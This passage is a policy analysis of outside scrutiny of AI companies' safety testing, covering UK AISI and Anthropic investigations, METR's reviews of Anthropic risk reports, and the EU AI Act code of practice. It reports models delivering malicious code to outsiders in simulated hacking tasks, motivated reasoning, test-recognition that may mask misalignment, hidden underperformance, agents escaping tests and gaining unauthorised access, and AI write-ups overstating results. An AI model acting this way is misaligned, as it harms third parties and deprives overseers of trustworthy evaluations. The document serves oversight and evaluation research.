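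Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", favoring conclusions that let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument for the maintainer being simulated, such as sometimes treating the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. They found no clearly bad arguments for the maintainer being real. This imbalance is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because the maintainer *was* real and arguments for a true conclusion are less likely to be bad. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable Claude models did, which is better evidence because it means a lack of ability does not explain the mistakes.

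Anthropic asked what the incident revealed about Mythos 5's alignment, or how reliably it acts as intended. It studied the worst run closely and examined the other eight. It judged the conduct about as serious as that in an earlier Mythos 5 incident, although the model had departed somewhat less from its task because it had tried permitted methods first. XenoSpectrum reported that models attacked less if they recognised the harm early but almost never stopped once they had begun. The UK replays started when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, which may partly explain why the clarifications had so little effect. The model might have been more cautious in replays from an earlier point.

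### Disagreement over the newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out how common such attacks were. Each began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
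| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached the limit on how much text it could process before the test ended. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

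UK AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that newer Claude models behaved much better, but they disagreed about why. Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed. In an assessment of its earlier incidents in September, Anthropic had reported that biased reasoning had declined across successive models. It hypothesised that updated training environments caused the decline, but it could not find a single root cause of the original problem.

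Järviniemi and colleagues were less willing to credit the training, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The fall from 60% to 1% or less could mean that the models have become safer or better at spotting tests. If they have only become better at spotting tests, the newer scores should not reassure a regulator much.

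Some of this disagreement may be due to access, since Anthropic could study how it had trained the models and UK AISI could not. But Anthropic's explanation also reflects well on the models it now sells. Settling this would require scenarios that the newer models cannot distinguish from real work, and UK AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic. It is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

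In the September assessment, Anthropic admitted that its "pre-release auditing did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. This may matter more to a regulator than the dispute over newer models, because the documents it receives before a release are based on that kind of testing.

GPT-6 Astra's result also conflicts with its developer's findings. OpenAI's tests with decoy targets had suggested a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, but UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra attacked more often than Sol. The tests covered different situations, so both sets of results could be accurate. Astra stated in 89% of the UK runs that the responses it received were fabricated, and it might have acted differently if it had believed they were real. It might also have recognised OpenAI's decoys as a trap. Someone who had seen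 only one of these tests might be wrongly confident about the direction of change.

### Inter-laboratory comparison

Other sciences use inter-laboratory comparisons to measure how much a result depends on the tester. Several laboratories measure the same sample and report their results without first seeing each other's. The organisers then compare the variation between laboratories with the variation when one laboratory repeats its own measurement. Bank supervisors do something similar when they ask several banks to assess the same test portfolio. For AI, the sample would be one fixed version of a model.

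Suppose five organisations each give the same biology test to the same model several times. Within any one organisation, repeated scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, but the organisations' average scores have a standard deviation of 6. A single score from one of them has a standard deviation of √(2² + 6²), or about 6.3 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, two organisations' scores will differ by up to 1.96 × √2 × 6.3 points, or about 17.5, in 95% of cases. A ten-point difference between two companies' models would then be weak evidence that the models themselves differ, even if each company had repeated its own test and got nearly the same score every time. The confidence interval in a model report usually leaves out this variation between organisations, because a company cannot estimate it alone.

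Joint testing by governments does not necessarily measure how much results vary between testers. The US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, but they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to NIST, the US standards institute. Dividing the work lets two teams cover more risks in a short time, but both teams would have to make the same measurement to estimate the variation between them.

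Neither the 2025 exchange nor the Mythos 5 investigations were inter-laboratory comparisons. OpenAI and Anthropic chose different tests, so when their results for o4-mini diverged, nobody could tell whether one team had been more careful or had measured something else. The Mythos 5 investigators also shared and discussed their findings. Järviniemi and colleagues ran their scenarios on a version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic had released, and used Claude Opus 5, one of the eight models being tested, both to run the simulations and to classify the results. There is no sign that this distorted the results, but it makes the two organisations' agreement less independent than it looks.

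Two testers would also be too few to measure how much results vary between laboratories, even if they had used the same method. With two laboratories and normally distributed results, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.4 to 32 times the estimate. With five, it runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times, which is still wide but could be useful. Both companies in the exchange had also volunteered, and both are among the three with the best grades for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's Index, so their results are weak evidence about companies that publish almost nothing.

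A better design would have two rounds. In the first, every organisation would follow the same written instructions, so differences in their scores would reflect how carefully they worked and anything the instructions left open. In the second, each would use whatever methods it thought best, and any further differences in scores would come from their choice of methods. Several organisations can agree on a score and all be wrong, so the organisers could also include a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, which would show which testers were right.

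Such an exercise seems feasible. OpenAI found its tests of Claude fairly straightforward to run, although it thought more standardisation would make the next round easier. It named the US and UK institutes as bodies that could help. It would be harder to get companies to let several outsiders test the same version of an unreleased model in the few weeks before launch.

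## Anthropic's risk reports and the outside reviews of them

Outsiders can also check a company's safety research by examining the argument the company builds on its tests, without repeating the tests. Anthropic makes such an argument in each of its risk reports. Since 2025 it has shown METR private versions of these reports, along with some of the evidence behind them. Anthropic chose METR as the reviewer and decided what METR could see.

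### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025, as practice for obligations it might later take on under its safety framework. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in harmful ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible.

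They considered nine routes to harm, such as hiding flaws in code or poisoning the training data of future models. They argued that all nine were less likely because Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

An argument like this can still hold if one claim is wrong, but it is less reliable if one mistake makes others more likely. Suppose each of the three claims has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. But a model that could hide its reasoning could also hide its goals. If a mistake about hidden reasoning raised the chance of a mistake about goals to 50%, the chance that all three are wrong would rise to 1 in 200.

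According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the full text of the report, a critical review by one of Anthropic's own teams, and internal evidence that Opus 4 was below one of the company's capability thresholds. METR interviewed key employees and gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. It could not publish the answers and had to assume that Anthropic gave many of them in good faith. METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to game the review.

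METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that a model might pursue a bad end "instinctually", without writing out any incriminating reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, so the objection only slightly lowered its confidence. It also pointed out that Anthropic had not reported results from trying to elicit the model's abilities with methods that use a lot of compute, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts. These might have made the model reliable on some hour-long software tasks.

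METR's review led Anthropic to change the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. Anthropic had also removed some technical details from the public version. METR found this reasonable, but persuaded the company to tell readers more about the evidence it had shared on how Opus 4 differed from earlier models.

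### A sound conclusion with weak evidence

Before METR (2026) finished its March review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic showed the reviewers five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's next review, in May, was much more critical. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field, but found the evidence inadequate.

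Part of that evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

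It would be a mistake for a regulator to pass this self-assessment just because no harm followed, since the same survey could have produced the same reassuring answer about a more dangerous model.

METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before fully automating it. Within months, this became their main dispute.

### The August 2026 report

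Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered the contractor chats for eleven months. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, welcomed this one in *Anthropic Risk Report* for revealing so much, on the assumption that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

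Anthropic had recently changed its threshold for automated AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explained that the new threshold has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its reviews of this question.

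Anthropic stated in the public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

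The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out the uncertainty. If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, for example, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance somewhat, but not enough to settle whether the true figure is above 2.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

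### What METR measured and what it inferred

On the same day, METR published a larger study of its own, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

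The main measurement used an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen before. It included unreleased models, counting each from the date when most employees could use it. Its other conclusions depended more on judgement.

| Question | METR's answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster has the index risen since October 2025? | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Calculated from Anthropic's scores |
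| What if the analysis makes other reasonable choices? | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Calculated from the same scores |
| What if it includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times | Calculated from a wider set of scores |
| How much faster is Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks? | About twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising | Judgement of most of the team, partly from redacted evidence |
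| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% | Subjective estimate, partly from redacted evidence |

Even the calculated figures rely on Anthropic, because METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the wider range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to how much is unknown, especially as METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to earlier scores for Anthropic's models being too low, or to the company tuning its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

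METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, but it was harder to separate AI's contribution from other factors. One researcher described trying many more ideas because AI had saved a day or two of programming on each. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence.

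A large gain for individuals can mean a much smaller one for the company. Cotra used a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to research, so progress grows with the square root of labour. Without more computing power, doubling the pace of discovery then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra added an allowance for ideas becoming harder to find and arrived at roughly ten times, close to the staff's estimate. The match does not strongly support either number, because the model's assumptions are very rough and the staff gave their estimate by voting with emoji.

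Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold also depends on what recent progress is compared with. METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much. If that period was 20% faster than METR's average, a factor of 1.9 becomes about 1.6. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described the August claim as using a third baseline, the current pace of research without AI. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times its old rate, so the factor on this baseline is about 1.7. A company could therefore accept all of METR's central estimates and still report a figure below two.

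### Redactions and the terms of review

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and list in general terms what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public cannot check this finding, which may be the most important one for a government.

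Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. This is plausible, and if faster AI research is dangerous, it is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redactions in the 2025 pilot had been small, and METR had considered them justified.

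Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on this. METR disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also recognised that it might lose access to companies in future for criticising the redactions.

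The terms for outside reviews had nevertheless improved. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic veto their review. They saw only the internal version of the report and none of the data behind it. Anthropic asked for minor changes but redacted nothing.

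Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

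In the week of METR's November publications, Anthropic stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without accepting that its August report was wrong.

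### Two readings of the case

The case can be read as a success for outside review. METR saw a private document, noticed that Anthropic sounded more confident in the public version, and published the discrepancy. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. METR's review may not have caused the declaration, since Anthropic's earlier filing suggests that it was already close to making one. But without METR, the public would probably not know how uncertain the company had been in August. Outside access had also helped before. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR employee who spent three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026 found several previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitored its own AI agents.

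On the other reading, the review was weak because Anthropic controlled both access and publication. The correction came 12 weeks after the report. If models were improving at twice the old rate, that was equivalent to nearly six months of earlier progress. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered with a flat no, arguing that METR had too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges wrote this before Anthropic gave up its veto, but the company did so voluntarily and could presumably change the terms again.

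Outside findings often have no visible effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 findings of significant risk from outside tests of leading models. For 154 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the true response rate is probably higher. But a regulator could not tell from public documents which problems remain.

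The second reading seems the better guide for regulators. METR found the discrepancy because Anthropic wrote down its doubts and handed them over. A less candid company could have kept its doubts out of the private version too, or refused the review. The case does suggest one useful check, however. A regulator with the power to demand the private version of a risk report could compare it with the public one in a few days, without repeating any tests.

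### How far expert judges agree

More access would help less if qualified reviewers could not agree on what counts as good research. There is little direct evidence on whether they can. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairs of safety research proposals, in which experts had labeled the better proposal. It estimated that people would match the experts' labels 77% of the time. The best AI model matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

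With 92 pairs, the 95% interval around the best model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so the score was barely distinguishable from chance. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

If each label came from one expert, and everyone was equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the human agreement rate of 77% would mean that each person was right about 87% of the time. A majority vote of three such people would be right about 95% of the time. Real reviewers often share training and assumptions, so the gain from adding reviewers would be smaller, but it is still a reason to have more than one reviewer check an important claim.

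Baig and colleagues tested judgements of proposals, and choosing between proposals requires a guess about which idea will work. A reviewer of a finished study can instead check the data and may find a plain error, such as the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no". Reviewers might therefore agree more about finished studies, particularly about how researchers carried them out, but perhaps not about whether the evidence justifies a release.

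### Safety research by AI agents

Companies have begun using AI agents for safety research, which could produce many more studies than people can review. Agents do well when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

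AI models do worse on open-ended problems, and their own write-ups can hide this. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated these results. Epoch AI could tell because it had the human method for comparison, but a regulator who receives a new safety study will usually have nothing similar. The test covered general AI research, but an inflated write-up of a safety study would be at least as troubling.

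One obvious response is to have AI review the work, and Anthropic has tried a version of this. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. An AI reviewer may well catch arithmetic errors and missing evidence, but the TASTE results give little reason to trust its judgement of which research is good. Claude also has an unusual conflict of interest when the report is about Claude. Human review is slower. METR's autumn assessment took about 28 person-weeks to answer essentially one question about one company.

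## The European Union's code of practice and its criteria for rigorous tests

METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it, whereas the European Union's AI Office can compel a company to hand over its evidence. A code of practice describes how the company should produce that evidence. Unlike STREAM, the code covers how to run a test as well as how to report one.

### From the AI Act to the code

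The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These models match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, and their effects on health, safety or society could spread widely. Under Article 55, providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The evaluations must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the article does not describe any.

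The code was meant to fill that gap. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable levels, leave a safety margin, and hold back or restrict a model whose risk it finds unacceptable.

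Signing is voluntary, but most relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the list.

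A company that did not sign the code has the same legal duties. Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In practice, it may have to follow much of the code anyway. Mätzler concluded in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies either to sign or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he has seen how the Office deals with them, but he also has an interest in providers taking the Office's requests seriously.

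### What the code means by rigour

Signatories must run their evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which the code divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity requires results that are "as accurate as scientifically possible" in the test setting. A company might show this with a large enough sample, repeated runs under different conditions, or precautions against test questions ending up in training data. It might show external validity by documenting how the test differs from real conditions.

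A test is reproducible if other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and settings. The company can show this by having the test repeated independently, or by giving the AI Office its data and code through a secure channel. A test of weapons knowledge can therefore count as reproducible even if its questions are kept secret from the public.

All these methods are only examples, so a company does not automatically break the code by skipping one, such as a calculation of statistical power. The AI Office would have to argue that the test as a whole was not rigorous.

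The rules on elicitation are firmer. A company must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers it is worried about could, and must give the model tools like those it will have in real products. It must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to do this well, since OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch Astra underperforming in secret.

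Many of the requirements depend on the phrase "state of the art". Samwald and colleagues define it as the forefront of research that goes beyond "best practice", and best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as best. The companies' own habits therefore help set the minimum. If every company tested its models badly, one that tested slightly less badly could claim to go beyond best practice, although the AI Office could point to better methods in published research.

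The people who run the tests need expertise in both AI evaluation and the risk being tested. The code lists a relevant PhD, a widely used test they designed, or three years of relevant work as signs of this expertise. Testers also need enough computing power and time. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests, far more than the hours or days some companies have allowed for considering results in the past.

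Independent outsiders must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model" and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences. This should rarely be true of a company's most capable new model. The second applies if the company looks for qualified evaluators early and finds none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty, but it can still release the model. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the second exception could become important.

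| Subject | Precise enough for a company to fail | Left largely to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | The test must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | How many questions are enough, and how closely the test must resemble real use |
| Elicitation | Testers must match the relevant attackers and the expected product | Who the relevant attackers are, and what they could do |
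| Time | None, since 20 business days is only an example | How long a particular test needs |
| Outside evaluators | They must test the model unless one of the two exceptions applies | Who is qualified, and how much access is adequate |
| Sample answers | The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test | Which tests are relevant |
| Updates | The AI Office must receive a new report on the most capable models every six months, with some exceptions | Whether a change is "material" enough to require one sooner |

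### The report to the AI Office

The model report must include the company's reasons for accepting the risk and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also include all relevant test results, how the company elicited and scored them, and how they compare with human scores where these exist. The samples that the code requires would have filled one of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the 2025 reports.

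This report must include changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new scaling law or a much more efficient type of model. A signatory cannot redact the report to protect its trade secrets, because the code allows redactions only where national security law requires them. The AI Office may therefore be entitled to some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment.

Companies do not need approval from the Office to release a model, but they must send the Office their report by the time of release. The Office can let a company acting in good faith send the report up to 15 business days later if the company provides an interim version without delay. The public may receive much less, because the code requires a published summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, and companies can leave out commercially sensitive information.

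### Applying the criteria to a hacking test

Suppose a company gives its new model 50 hacking challenges, with one attempt at each. The model solves 20, or 40%. The company has promised extra safeguards if the model solves 50%, so it reports that the model is below the threshold.

The AI Office could first ask about sampling error. If the challenges are a random sample of the relevant kind, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 54%, so the model's true ability could be above the threshold. The company would have needed about 93 challenges for a score of 40% to rule this out. The Office could ask the company for its calculation of statistical power and why it thought a ten-point safety margin was enough.

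A single attempt may also be too few. Hackers can often try again, and they usually know when they have succeeded. Suppose that ten of the 30 failures were on challenges where the model had a 20% chance of success at each attempt. With four more attempts at each, it would solve about six of the ten, and its score would rise to 52%. Since the code requires testers to match the attackers' elicitation, the company would need a good reason for stopping at one attempt. Repeated attempts have a precedent in chemical and biological tests, for which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records results based on five attempts.

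The Office might then read transcripts of the model's work. If a software fault had spoiled five of the 50 runs, a random sample of five transcripts would have only a 42% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of 20 would have a 93% chance. The code allows the Office to ask for a sufficiently large number of additional samples, and it should do so in a case like this.

The Office could check external validity by asking how the simulated network differed from a real one. A network without defenders makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A model also looks safer than it is if it recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. The Office could also request the dates when testers received the model and finished their work, any report by an outside evaluator, and the code and test environment needed to repeat the test.

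The company might do badly on nearly all of these questions. But the code does not state that 50 challenges are too few or that a model must have five attempts, so the Office would have to argue both points itself.

### Powers since August 2026

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a company has complied, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states. The Office can also run tests to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel (European Commission, *Article 92*). Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

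The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details of the Article 92 power. The Commission can demand a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and any access the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests the Commission runs. When choosing outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with the company or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of a breach.

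On paper, these powers solve much of the problem with the reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Under them, a company does not choose the reviewer or decide what the reviewer can see. The Commission could demand internal drafts, and the company could not end the review by withdrawing its cooperation.

### How the Commission has used them

The Commission prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which it has held with providers since 2025. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered model security, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor models after release. The Commission did not send the safety questions to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. It separately asked more than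 30 companies about copyright.

The next requests concerned accidents over the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who told providers in September to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of recalls. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Office requested information because it was not satisfied with the documents the two companies had volunteered. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments, and about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

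*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing cases against both companies and could open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. It does not appear to have tested a model under Article 92, ordered a corrective measure or fined anyone under these powers.

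It is also unclear whether the law covers what happened. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents took place during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have doubted this. The code requires signatories to complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market, but during development it allows lighter tests that do not have to meet the criteria for rigour.

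The reported questions have mostly been about security, access and incidents, so companies still have little public guidance on which capability tests the Office would reject as badly designed.

Staffing may limit how many tests the Office can examine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. As a rough comparison, METR's autumn assessment took about 28 person-weeks. At that rate, assessing each of the code's four risks once a year at ten companies would take 1,120 person-weeks, or about 24 full-time staff. That seems affordable for the EU, if it can hire people with the right skills. Pour Demain and other groups have also urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies'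 test results, since the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

### European standards

The code is meant to be a stopgap. Article 55 lets companies rely on it until a harmonised standard is available, meaning a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that followed such a standard would be presumed to comply with the duties it covers, a presumption that signing the code does not give.

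No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. Work on standards under the AI Act has focused on "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and even that work has been slow. Lawfare described a proposal to delay the duties for those systems until as late as December 2027, depending partly on whether the standards were ready. The delay would not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

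Some of the code's terms are not yet fully defined. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what should make an outside evaluator qualified and independent. The code requires evaluators to have no financial dependence on the company, but sets no limit on how much of their income can come from the company.

### Who defines a good test

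*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argued that access will not be enough while the Office judges companies by the companies' own definitions. Many decisions in a safety test look technical but depend on values. For example, OpenAI's choice to count Astra's refusals as successes reflects a judgement that missing a dangerous ability is worse than exaggerating one. Martino Lena also pointed to OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and to Anthropic's decision not to give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

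She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where a company has to make such a choice. One entry might be how to treat refusals. Companies would record what they decided at each point and why. The Office would not tell them what to choose, but it could compare their answers and question companies whose answers differed from the rest.

The code already covers part of this. Companies must describe how they scored their tests, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and be able to justify their choice of methods if the Office asks. The Office could therefore start a private version of the taxonomy from the reports it has. The proposal's main benefit would be that companies would answer the same questions in a comparable form. However, they might answer with boilerplate, and a company that counted refusals as failures could disclose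 this and keep doing it.

Samwald and colleagues argue against fixing the test methods in the code, because the best ways to test these models are still changing and the code should leave room for better ones. Martino Lena also considers fixed safety standards overly optimistic. Recent experience supports them. A rule written in early 2025 might have required the single-answer version of the virology test, which did not show that o3 was better than o1. A fixed set of simulations would also become less useful as models learned to recognise it.

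This is a good argument against prescribing particular benchmarks, but a weaker one against rules of basic scientific practice. Whichever test they use, companies could decide on the threshold and how to treat refusals before they see a score, and a rule requiring this would not go out of date when a better test appeared. The code has no such rule, and signatories can revise their safety frameworks at any time if they record the change and the reasons for it. The Office could discover that a company had raised a threshold after seeing a bad result, but to object it would have to argue that the new threshold was not "appropriate".

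## California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it

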